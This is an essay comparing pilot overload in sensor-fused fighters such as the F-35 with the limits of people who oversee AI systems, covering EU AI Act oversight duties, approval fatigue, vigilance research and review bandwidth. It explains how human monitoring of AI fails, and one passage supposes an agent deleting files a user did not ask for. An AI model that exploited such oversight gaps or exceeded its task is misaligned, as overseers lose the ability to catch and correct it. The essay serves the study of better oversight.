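# Information overload in fused fighter displays and the limits of human oversight of AI

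## The crowded cockpit and the question it raises about AI

Information overload in a cockpit occurs when an aircraft's sensors and computers present more than the pilot can take in and act on. This is an old worry in aviation, and it now centers on the most advanced fighters in service. According to general reference accounts, an active electronically scanned array (AESA) radar, which can work in several modes at once, may give the lone pilot of an American F-22 or F-35 or a Russian Su-57 more information than that pilot can adequately use. People who check the work of AI systems face something that looks similar. They have to judge the results of a fast machine, and their attention does not grow with its output. Whether they can learn anything from pilots depends on the basis for the overload claim and on what each job involves.

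### Where the overload claim comes from

The claim has less support than its wide circulation suggests. People usually cite *Rivals Target JSF*, a November 2010 Aviation Week article by the trade journalist Bill Sweetman. *Rivals Target JSF* covers a conference where people from competing programs compared their jets with the F-35, which was then five years behind schedule. Commander Steve Comstock, from the US Navy office that runs the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, told the audience that he had been proud of flying alone, but that after the Super Hornet received its AESA radar "a lot of pride-swallowing went on." Sweetman added that a crew of two makes the best use of a radar that switches rapidly between modes, because the pilot can manage the air picture while a weapon system operator in the back seat searches for ground targets. Major Chris Cassem of the US Air Force Weapons School also praised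 the second seat in his F-15E.

Sweetman does not write that pilots of the F-22 or F-35 have too much to look at, and does not mention the Su-57. Somebody later extended a remark about one naval fighter to these three other aircraft. The original remark was a journalist's judgment with no measurements behind it. It was based on the opinions of two officers who represented programs with two-seat jets, at an event from which the F-35 office had withdrawn.

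The judgment may still be right. The F-35's own developers started from much the same worry, that raw sensor data could overwhelm one person. In Second Line of Defense's *The Baseline F-35* (2012), a speaker from the program recalled the reasoning that pilots think well only when they have time, so "We've got to return time to the pilot" by giving routine computation to processors. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development and Verification* (2018) gives the same aim as "returning the pilot to the role of tactician." Both camps had an aircraft to sell, and they disagreed about whether software or a second person should absorb the data.

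That disagreement predates the AESA radar. The U.S. Naval Institute's *One Seat Versus Two* (1986) contrasted aircraft such as the F-14, which had a crew member dedicated to the radar, with the single-seat Hornet, whose pilot could work the radar through switches on the throttle and stick. A second seat does not guarantee spare capacity, either. In Aviation Week's *Fighter backseaters to have hands full, Super Hornet PM says*, the Navy program manager predicted that the new radars would keep the back-seater busy too.

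### What the pilot has to deal with

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. Older fighter radars used an antenna that motors swung from side to side, so they could look only where it was pointing. An AESA radar instead has "hundreds of T/R modules," as Bill McHenry of Lockheed Martin put it in Aviation Today's *AESA's Advantages* (2008), and each of these small units both transmits and receives. A computer shifts the timing of the signal slightly from one module to the next, so the waves reinforce one another in one direction and largely cancel in the rest. Changing those shifts moves the beam almost instantly, without moving any hardware. The radar can search the sky for a fraction of a second, look at the ground, and return to the sky, quickly enough that both tasks seem continuous. On the Super Hornet, this technique, called interleaving, lets the radar constantly monitor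 other aircraft while tracking objects on the ground, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *F/A-18 fighter-bomber's next-generation radar technology uses COTS, is ready for network-centric warfare*.

The radar is one of several sensors. In earlier jets, each sensor had its own readout, and pilots combined the readouts in their heads. With a fused display, the computer combines the sensor data first and shows the pilot a single picture, on a screen or in the helmet, made up of tracks. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Fusion saves the pilot a great deal of mental work, but it also means the pilot sees the computer's conclusions rather than the sensor readings.

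The pilot of a single-seat fighter has to read those conclusions while flying the aircraft, watching fuel, talking on the radio, keeping track of wingmen and selecting weapons, and may also have to turn hard to avoid a missile. Sweetman notes that rules of engagement have historically required pilots to identify a distant target by eye or by more than one technical means before firing. Each of these tasks adds to workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, and leaves less capacity for reading the display.

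### Four jobs that go by the name of oversight

The reviewer's side of the comparison also needs breaking down, because "human oversight" of AI is a loose term. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) polices how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines the term as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. At least four jobs fit that definition, and they strain people in different ways.

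One form of human oversight is approving an action beforehand. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, pauses before a step such as deleting a file and waits for permission. In principle the person can take as long as the decision needs, but in practice the requests keep coming. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, a decline researchers call approval fatigue.

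Watching a system as it runs is a different job, because the person has to keep up with the machine. In the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver's only task was to notice the rare moment when she had to take over. When it came, she was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS recounts that US accident investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to keep her attention on the road.

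Most people probably picture human oversight of AI as checking finished outputs, such as a radiologist reading a mammogram next to an AI's suggested score or a developer reading code that an agent wrote. The output doesn't change during the review, so the reviewer can go back over it, but unreviewed outputs accumulate in the meantime. Researchers treat this kind of review as the key to overseeing any AI system, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), although the empirical work consists mostly of controlled studies with artificial tasks. There is much less evidence on how people oversee AI in their ordinary work.

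Auditing comes last, after the decisions have taken effect, so it cannot protect the people those decisions affected. Auditors can work slowly and choose what to examine. They draw a sample from the logs and look for patterns of error. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a defined sampling rate and offers 10% as an example.

One person often holds several of these jobs. A developer working with an agent grants permissions, judges accuracy and thinks about what could go wrong, while also trying to finish a piece of software. This position resembles the pilot's more than an inspector's does. Many agent systems depend on such people's judgment. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

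### What European law expects of the overseer

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people assigned to the task must be in a position to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
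- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something equivalent.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

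These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring (the Act's Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices (Annex I). A type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

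Article 14 presumes that the overseer can do all this, but it sets no limit on how many outputs one person may have to judge and no minimum time for judging them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. The description is apt, since the Act relies on the reviewer but has no rule for checking how much the reviewer can handle. A defender of the law could reply that oversight must be "effective" and in proportion to the risk, and that an overseer with ten times too much to read is plainly not effective. That seems a fair reading, but someone would still have to decide how much one overseer can read.

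Other provisions help only a little. Under Article 26(2), as *EU AI Act Human Oversight* summarizes it, the organization that uses the system must ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include adequate staffing. Under the July 2026 amendments, however, organizations need not guarantee any specific level of AI literacy in any individual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act puts the duty concerning automation bias on the companies that provide AI systems, it does not deal adequately with design and working context, which also cause the bias.

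The EDPS comes closest to addressing capacity. Its checklist includes realistic time for review, a maximum workload quota for each shift, and no other tasks during oversight work. But the checklist gives no number for the quota, and it is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance.

### Oversight bandwidth and three different shortages

Oversight bandwidth is a useful name for this missing quantity, which is the amount of AI output that a person or group can check to a stated depth in a given time. The definition has to include depth because people can get through far more material by only glancing at it. If a proper check takes six minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for checking, the bandwidth is 60 items a day. If 300 items arrive in a day, the review load (the number of items multiplied by the time each needs) is 30 hours. The reviewer can check 60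 items properly and leave 240 unread, or spend 72 seconds on each and sign off on all 300, which looks better in the records.

AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review, about a third more than the 29.6% the other needed.

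Three separate shortages can leave a reviewer unable to cope, and it matters which one the reviewer has. People tend to call all of them overload.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which AI agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and notes that the activity compounds as the number of agents grows. Extra reviewers help with this problem of volume, if an organization can find and pay them.

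A person with only one thing to watch can still have too little time to react. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. There was only one truck, which any driver would recognize, and a second driver in the car would not have added any time. Volume and time are easy to confuse because high volume often leaves little time for each item. Content moderators on social media get seconds per post largely because there are so many posts, whereas the time available on the highway depended on the car's speed.

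More time does not make up for a lack of expertise. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges have used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner, and many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, according to the EDPS. They would have had the same problem with plenty of time and only one case to review, or with help from a colleague who lacked the same training.

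Real oversight failures rarely have only one kind of cause. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to divide job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some of their managers discouraged or forbade overrides. More capacity for oversight would not have removed that last obstacle.

The complaint at the 2010 conference was about the volume of information and the time available to handle it. One person struggles to work the sky and the ground together, but nobody there suggested that a single-seat pilot could not understand an AESA radar. This limits what we can learn from the cockpit about overseeing AI. Results that stem from the limits of human attention should apply to anyone who supervises a machine, including someone at a desk reading an agent's code, but results that stem from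 the speed of air combat or from years of training on one display may not apply at all. We therefore have to ask whether each result about pilots also holds for people who review an AI's work.

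## How sensor fusion reduces many signals to one picture

### When pilots merged the data themselves

Warwick explained in Flight International, while the F-22 was still in development, that fighters without sensor fusion had separate displays for the radar, the electronic-warfare equipment and the datalink, so pilots had to merge the data in their heads. The electronic-warfare display showed signals from other radars, such as those that guide anti-aircraft missiles. The datalink received reports from friendly forces by radio. If a blip appeared on the radar screen and a warning appeared on the screen next to it, the pilot had to work out whether one aircraft had caused both.

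Michael Skaff, who flew the F-16 and later became Lockheed Martin's principal engineer for the F-35's pilot interface, recounts that manufacturers kept adding sensors, each with its own controls and display, until the pilot became a "sensor manager" with little time left for tactics (Skaff, 2013). According to Lockheed Martin, pilots spent minutes setting up radar scans and adjusting the antenna's tilt, the gain and the refresh rate, while also watching several displays to run an intercept.

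Adding a second crew member moved this work to the back seat but did not remove it. A weapon system operator in an F-15E told Skaff that he scanned three displays, made control inputs, built a mental picture for his pilot and then compared notes by voice with the operators in the other three aircraft of the flight. Skaff writes that experienced operators did this extremely well, but that gaining the experience took hundreds of hours.

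Skaff designed the replacement for these cockpits, and his employer sells it, so he has a reason to criticize them. But Fraioli, an Air Force captain who trained intelligence staff for the F-35, made a similar point in *Intelligence Support for the F-35A Lightning II*. She wrote that older fighters put a "significantly larger information burden" on the pilot. Like Skaff, she gives no measurement.

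Engineers first put all the sensor data on one screen. Pilots no longer had to look back and forth between displays, but each sensor still drew its own symbols, so a single aircraft could appear several times. Skaff once flew against fighters that had just received an early datalink, which drew every friendly and hostile track, with its speed and altitude, on top of the radar display. His side joked afterwards that the opposing pilots "died with more SA [situation awareness] than anyone," because they had stared at the screen and forgotten about the fight outside the canopy.

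### From detection to display

Fusion software combines duplicate sensor reports before they reach the screen. In an example that Aviation Today (2018) reported from Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for fusion, 35 aircraft are near an F-35. The infrared sensor might detect all 35 by their heat, but it gives only a direction for each and can't tell friend from foe. The electronic-warfare receivers pick up 22, and six are within the radar's field of view. That makes 63 reports about 35 aircraft, not counting any from other jets.

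A single detection gives little indication of where an aircraft is going, so the software links successive detections into a track. For a maneuvering aircraft, it may also estimate acceleration. Each track includes an estimate of its own accuracy, which the software later uses to determine how much weight to give each source.

Reports from different sensors have to refer to the same moment and use the same coordinates before anyone can compare them. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a paper on connected cars, puts this alignment first, and it matters more in the air. If a jet is flying at 250 meters per second, two perfect measurements of its position taken 0.4 seconds apart will differ by 100 meters.

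The next step is association, in which the software tests whether new data belong to an existing track or to a new object. If the data fit an existing track, the software combines them with what it already has, drawing on each sensor's strengths. For example, an infrared sensor may measure direction very accurately but distance poorly or not at all, while a radar measures distance very accurately but direction only fairly well. The fused track then takes most of its direction from the infrared sensor and its distance from the radar.

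At the same time, the software estimates whether the object is friendly or hostile, what class of aircraft or ground system it belongs to, and its exact type, with a confidence level for each. F-35 pilots can also program conditions from the rules of engagement in advance, and the software then checks whether a track meets them.

According to Lockheed Martin, about once a second the software ranks every track and checks whether its position and identity are accurate and complete enough. A nearby target gets a high priority because the pilot will soon have to decide what to do about it. When a track falls short, the software sends a request to a scheduler that controls the sensors, and the scheduler weighs the request against the need to keep searching for new objects. If the infrared sensor has found something but can't measure its distance, the scheduler points the radar along the same line.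 The new measurement then goes back into the association step.

The sensors also fill gaps in one another's coverage. Six infrared cameras on the F-35's skin cover every direction, an area of about 41,000 square degrees, whereas the radar covers about 10,000, according to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012). When an aircraft leaves the radar's view, the cameras can maintain the track until the radar picks it up again. This happens automatically, which saves the pilot work but also means that the priority ranking of tracks influences what evidence the jet collects. The sensors look at a low-priority track less often, so it may stay vague.

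The pilot sees a map of the surroundings with a red diamond for each foe, a green circle for each friend and a yellow square for each suspect. If everything works, the 63 reports in Frey's example become 35 symbols. The pilot can ask for more about a particular track, but the basic symbol reduces a confidence percentage to one of three categories.

### The arithmetic of merging two reports

A simple example, using only an aircraft's sideways position, shows how the combining and matching work and how they go wrong. The radar measures this position with an error of 100 meters, and the infrared sensor measures it with an error of 20 meters. These errors are standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the radar's reports fall within 100 meters of the true position.

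Taking the plain average of the two reports would be a mistake. Its error would be about 51 meters, much worse than using the infrared sensor alone. The standard method is to weight each report by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its error:

- radar weight: 1/100² = 0.0001
- infrared weight: 1/20² = 0.0025
- error of the combined estimate: √(1/(0.0001 + 0.0025)) ≈ 19.6 meters.

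The infrared report therefore gets 96% of the weight and the radar report 4%. Accuracy in this direction improves only slightly, from 20 meters to 19.6. The pilot mostly gains by seeing one symbol instead of two, and the merged track also has the radar's good measurement of distance.

Before merging the two reports, the software has to establish that they describe the same aircraft. Both contain errors, so they will rarely agree exactly. The expected spread of the gap between them is √(100² + 20²), or about 102 meters. A common rule accepts a match if the gap is less than three times this spread (three sigma), which here is 306 meters. If the reports are 300 meters apart, the software merges them and places the aircraft about 12 meters from the infrared report, on the side toward the radar report. If they are 320 meters apart, the software keeps them separate, and one real aircraft appears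 on the display as two. The 20-meter difference that creates this false track is far smaller than the radar's ordinary error.

Engineers call this test gating. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the general form for any number of dimensions, which uses a quantity called the squared Mahalanobis distance:

m² = (z − z̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − z̄)

Here z is the new report, z̄ is the report predicted from the existing track, and S describes the expected spread of the difference between them. In one dimension, m² is the squared gap divided by the squared spread. The 300-meter gap gives 8.7, which is inside the three-sigma limit of 9, and the 320-meter gap gives 9.8, which is outside it. For a radar that measures both distance and direction, a limit of about 9.21 keeps 99% of true matches. In heavy traffic, a gate like this can cut the possible matches for each track from dozens to a handful.

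If the errors are purely random, the three-sigma rule rejects a true match about once in 370 comparisons. Software that made 35 such comparisons a second would reject one about every 11 seconds. A tracker can wait for several mismatches in a row before it shows a new object. This prevents many false tracks but delays the display of real new objects.

A designer could also widen the limit, but then the system is more likely to merge different aircraft into one. Suppose two jets fly 200 meters apart, and the radar reports only one while the infrared sensor reports only the other. The table gives the chance of each mistake in a single comparison.

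| Matching limit | One aircraft stays split in two | Two aircraft pass as one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 sigma (204 m) | 4.6% | 52% |
| 3 sigma (306 m) | 0.27% | 85% |
| 4 sigma (408 m) | 0.006% | 98% |

No limit eliminates both mistakes. Real systems do better than the table because they also compare speed, altitude and identity over many measurements, but they still need a limit. Where to set it depends on the consequences of each mistake. An extra symbol clutters the display and may send a pilot after an aircraft that isn't there, while a missing one may leave the pilot unaware of an enemy.

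This arithmetic depends on the software having accurate error figures. If the radar's real error rises to 150 meters while the software still assumes 100, a true pair will fail the three-sigma test about 4% of the time, roughly 16 times as often as before. These failures would look like extra aircraft on the display.

The weighting also assumes that the reports are independent. If a jet sent its infrared estimate to a wingman, and the wingman's computer sent it back as if it were a new observation, combining the two copies would reduce the calculated error from 20 meters to 14 without any new measurement. The F-35 guards against this by sending other jets only what its own sensors have observed. It can still use information received from others, which Frey calls "rumors," in its own picture.

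### What the pilot no longer sees

Merging removes information along with the clutter. Once the software has combined two reports that were 300 meters apart, the pilot sees one symbol and no sign that the positions differed. Lockheed Martin's engineers built in a way to show only one sensor's tracks, but it was for test pilots, who needed to check the sensors one at a time. *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (Defense Update, 2017) cites a Pentagon test report which found that pilots also couldn't bring back a track once it had timed out and left the display. This is a problem with missile radars, which often switch on only briefly.

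The designers intended the filtering to go unnoticed. When Lockheed Martin was competing to build the F-35, Carl Huncharek, a deputy director on its team, told Warwick that the system "decides what is important" and that the merging of the jet's own data with outside data was "totally transparent" to the pilot. He meant that the pilot would not have to notice the merging, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean when they ask for transparent AI.

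Identification depends on mission data files, which people prepare before the flight using intelligence on known radars and other threats. The electronic-warfare receivers measure the features of an incoming signal, and the computer looks for a match in the file. Fox News' *Air Force Develops Threat Data Base for F-35* reported that the Air Force planned 12 such files for different regions. Without current files the jet "might not know what it is looking at," Brigadier General Scott Pleus, who headed the Air Force's F-35 integration office, said in Breaking Defense's *F-35 Threat Library Still Way Too Slow; Light Pilots Cleared to Fly* (2017). Pleus agreed that updates were arriving too slowly, which his predecessor had called the program's biggest problem two years before.

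Breaking Defense's *F-22, F-35 Outsmart Test Ranges, AWACS* (2016) reports that the F-35's software left simulated enemy radars off the display because their signals did not match known threats. The F-35s were flying simulated combat missions around Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the "enemy" radars were often "a little radar dish on a stick" attached to a computer, in the words of the F-35 pilot Lieutenant Colonel Scott Gunn. The imitation signals were good enough for older aircraft, but Gunn said the Air Force almost had to "dumb down the system" so that the F-35 would accept an imperfect match as "good enough to display."

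The software was right, in a sense, since there were no real missile sites at Eglin, but the same logic could hide a real radar that was sending an unfamiliar signal. However, this is one pilot's account of one training range, and other evidence suggests a different problem. Breaking Defense's 2015 article *Threat Data Biggest Worry For F-35A’s IOC* described sensors that often could not identify what they had detected, so pilots got too many warnings, with a high rate of false alarms. Both reports treat the threat file as crucial, but only the 2016 report describes the software hiding anything.

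In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, American F-35s on NATO's eastern flank encountered an SA-20, a Russian-made air defense system that intelligence had already shown was there. Colonel Craig Andrle explained in Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) that the jet did not identify it, possibly because the Russians were using a mode they had been saving for wartime. The jet did flag the object, and personnel updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. Trevithick (2026) concludes in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* that the F-35 still flags signals missing from its library but gives the pilot less specific information about them.

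So the F-35 has hidden unmatched radars at least once, but it doesn't do so as a rule. None of these accounts gives the exact criterion for what appears on the display. A pilot looking at an empty patch of the map therefore can't be sure whether the sensors found nothing there or the software left something out.

Lockheed Martin is now trying to shorten the wait for new files. In a flight test that Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February, an AI model independently identified radar emitters and showed the results on the pilot's display. Engineers then labeled the new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Trevithick points out that the company did not give the total time from collecting the data to uploading the new version. The pilot saw the older system's answer as well as the model's. Showing both helps the pilot notice disagreements, but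 it also adds one more thing to judge.

The pilot has fewer items to read but must rely on the matching limit, the assumed sensor errors and the threat file. Fusion may remove a disagreement between the radar and the warning receiver that the pilot could have noticed on separate displays. Similarly, an AI-written summary of a log can leave out the one line that should have worried its reader.

The old cockpit was not necessarily safer. Pilots who merged data in their heads must also have counted one aircraft as two or two as one, especially when tired or under attack, and no screen showed those errors. Engineers can measure and correct a fixed matching rule, but a flaw in the software or the file affects every jet that carries it, whereas two pilots merging data themselves would probably make different mistakes.

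### From "low workload" to "manageable"

The F-35's designers stopped expecting fusion to make the pilot's job easy. When the program began in the 1990s, they aimed for "low workload," according to SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot* (2012), which is written in the design team's voice. They came to see this as unrealistic in an area dense with targets and modern air and ground threats, and aimed instead for a "manageable single seat" workload.

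Fusion removes duplicate reports, but it can't reduce the number of aircraft. In Frey's example it turns 63 reports into 35 symbols, but if 70 aircraft were nearby, even perfect fusion would show 70 symbols. Ranking them shows the pilot where to look first, but somebody still has to decide what to do about each one that matters. The pilot's workload therefore grows with the number of real objects and is heaviest in the dense fights the Air Force bought the jet for.

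"Manageable" is also a harder goal to test than "low." The article gives no limit on the number of tracks or decisions per minute, and no target for the pilot's spare attention. A workload counts as manageable if the pilot copes, so people may discover that it is too high only when a pilot fails to cope. Skaff also gives no measurements to support the claim that the shared picture "doesn't increase workload." The design team did acknowledge that adding better hardware eventually brings diminishing returns, because each new capability can add to the pilot's work.

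Pilots who fly these jets say the remaining limit is the pilot. Monessa Balzhiser, a production and training pilot for Lockheed Martin, praised the F-35's display in The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion* because she could remove whatever she did not need, but she said "it becomes a matter of how well a pilot can process all that data." Major David Deptula, who flew the F-22, said of his own jet that the limitation "is me" at the 2016 event where Gunn told the Eglin story. He wanted aircraft to pass information directly to one another without a person in between.

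## Why one person saturates and stops checking

A person supervising a machine can saturate, meaning they receive more information than they can process. They can also stop looking closely because the machine is nearly always right. Reducing the load fixes saturation, but it may not help a person who has stopped looking closely, and a quiet screen can make inattention worse. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in laboratories and with tasks much simpler than flying a jet or reviewing code.

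### Limits on memory and attention

Working memory holds what a person is using, such as a phone number between reading it and dialing it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four when people can't rehearse or group the items. What counts as one item depends on experience, since a veteran pilot may remember four jets in formation as a single item. So neither number sets a maximum for the symbols on a display, but nobody keeps 35 separate tracks in mind. The pilot has to keep looking back at the screen, which may have changed in the meantime.

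A code reviewer can look back too, but judging whether a change is safe may mean keeping in mind the original request, the changed function, several places that use it, and what the tests cover.

How much a person can attend to also depends on which tasks they combine. Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, proposed in his multiple-resource theory that people have several partly separate supplies of mental capacity. He distinguished seeing from hearing, words from spatial information, and perceiving and thinking from responding. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same supply. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, and a spoken missile warning can reach a pilot whose eyes are busy. By the same logic, a written summary of an agent's work competes for the reviewer's attention with the code they are trying to read.

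Tasks that draw on separate mental resources can still interfere with each other. A difficult phone call distracts a driver even though it doesn't use the eyes. The theory predicts which tasks will clash better than it predicts how much one person can do in an hour.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on about 10 bits of information per second, while their senses gather about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, a guesser who usually wins can single out one thing from about a million (2²⁰) possibilities, or 20 bits. The other player picked that thing from the same possibilities in a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits per second or less. A fast typist also produces about 10 bits per second, hitting about 10 keys a second.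 Each letter of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable.

Zheng and Meister reviewed earlier studies rather than running new experiments, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that they left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate." But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

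The choice of what to count matters even for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. This makes it a poor measure of the work involved in reviewing. If 1% of an AI system's outputs are bad, a verdict of "approve" or "reject" carries at most about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always the expected one. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each output would have a rate of about 0.0002 bits per second, since nearly all the effort goes into reading and reasoning that the verdict doesn't record.

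The estimate of 10 bits per second supports the idea that people follow one train of thought at a time and can't speed it up much when a machine produces more. But dividing an AI system's output by that figure doesn't give a measure of oversight bandwidth.

### Why fewer symbols may not cure overload

Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) argued in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force, that responding to this slowness by showing people less misreads the problem. In a shorter version of the paper, Woods and colleagues compare three ways of describing data overload. People who see it as clutter try to remove items from the screen. People who see it as too much work for the time available hand some of the work to a machine. Woods and his colleagues think the main difficulty is finding out which data matter when nobody can know that in advance.

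The meaning of an item depends on its context. The line "deleted 14 files" in an agent's log is routine if the user asked for a cleanup and alarming if the user asked for a spelling correction. A filter that looks only at the line cannot distinguish the two cases, so if it hides routine deletions, it may also hide the alarming one. Similarly, a track on a pilot's map may matter only because of where a friendly tanker is flying.

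Woods and colleagues conclude that "organisation precedes selectivity." They argue that designers should first arrange data so that relationships, events and contrasts stand out, and people can then select for themselves. Human vision is good at this kind of selection, such as spotting a friend in a crowd. They offer a diagnosis and design principles, but they don't measure how much a better arrangement would help. Sensor fusion usefully removes true duplicates, but it leaves the pilot the harder task of organising the remaining data.

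### Measuring workload and awareness

Researchers can't observe saturation directly, so they often ask people about it. The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. They then compare the factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a participant chooses a factor becomes its weight.

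Suppose a pilot rates mental demand 80, time pressure 90, effort 70, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, and chooses them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. The score is:

(5×80 + 4×90 + 3×70 + 2×40 + 1×30 + 0×10) / 15 = 72

There is no agreed score at which a person saturates, so a score of 72 means little by itself. The questionnaire works best for comparing two designs. People fill it in afterwards, so one overall score can hide the ten seconds in which the pilot missed a warning. A more serious problem for AI review is that people who have stopped checking may honestly report a low workload. A low score could therefore mean either that a tool makes checking easy or that nobody checks anymore.

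Situation awareness needs a different test. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot might notice that a track has turned, realize it is now heading for the tanker, and predict that it will be within missile range in 90 seconds. A fused display helps most directly with the first level.

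Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions such as where each aircraft is and which one poses the greatest threat, and researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record. This catches people who wrongly believe they know what is going on, whom a questionnaire about their own awareness would miss. Endsley reported in 1995 that the pauses had no measurable effect on participants' performance.

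SAGAT still has gaps. It tests memory, so it penalizes an operator who can't recall an altitude but knows where to look it up. An operator may also answer every question correctly and then fail to act. The test requires a simulator that can be paused and that holds the correct answers, which few reviewers of AI output have. Researchers write the questions in advance, so the test can't detect ignorance of anything they didn't think to ask about.

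### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts that the longer the crews watched, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

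Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface one step every second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of movements. Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low, but a 30-minute break restored it fully. Participants who also had to wait for a telephone message did worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message encouraged them to try harder. Warning other participants that a pretend aircraft was about to enter a danger zone made no difference.

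People who monitor for long periods miss more as time passes, but they still notice much of what they are watching for. Accuracy in Mackworth's experiments generally fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, which would make someone a poor safeguard. Shalev's conclusion that sustained performance over long periods is "beyond human capacity" is too strong if it suggests that people stop noticing anything.

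Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, how well a person can tell a target from a non-target, and the criterion, how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. If people become more reluctant to report, they will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, even if their sensitivity hasn't changed. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a change in the criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found lower sensitivity in most of them.

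Thomson and colleagues challenged the evidence for this loss of sensitivity in 2016. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If false alarms can't fall any further, growing reluctance to report a target produces only extra misses, which looks like lost sensitivity. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words, and for one group they included the names of other creatures as lures. Comparing responses to the targets and the lures showed that people's criterion for reporting a target had shifted but their sensitivity had not. Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument had serious theoretical and methodological problems. More recent work adds a third explanation, that people have brief lapses in which they respond to nothing. When Román-Caballero and colleagues allowed for lapses in a 2022 reanalysis of a large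 data set, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

Some of the reluctance may be reasonable. Craig reviewed 30 studies in 1978 and found that people tend to start by expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the true rate. A reviewer who learns that an AI system rarely makes mistakes may flag less for the same reason, even if they aren't tired.

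Most of these experiments used dull, simple displays, and results for complex ones conflict. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined almost from the start. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Mackworth's half hour is therefore not a reliable shift limit for pilots or code reviewers.

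### Searching for something rare

Reviewing finished outputs one after another is more like searching than watching. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images somewhat like baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

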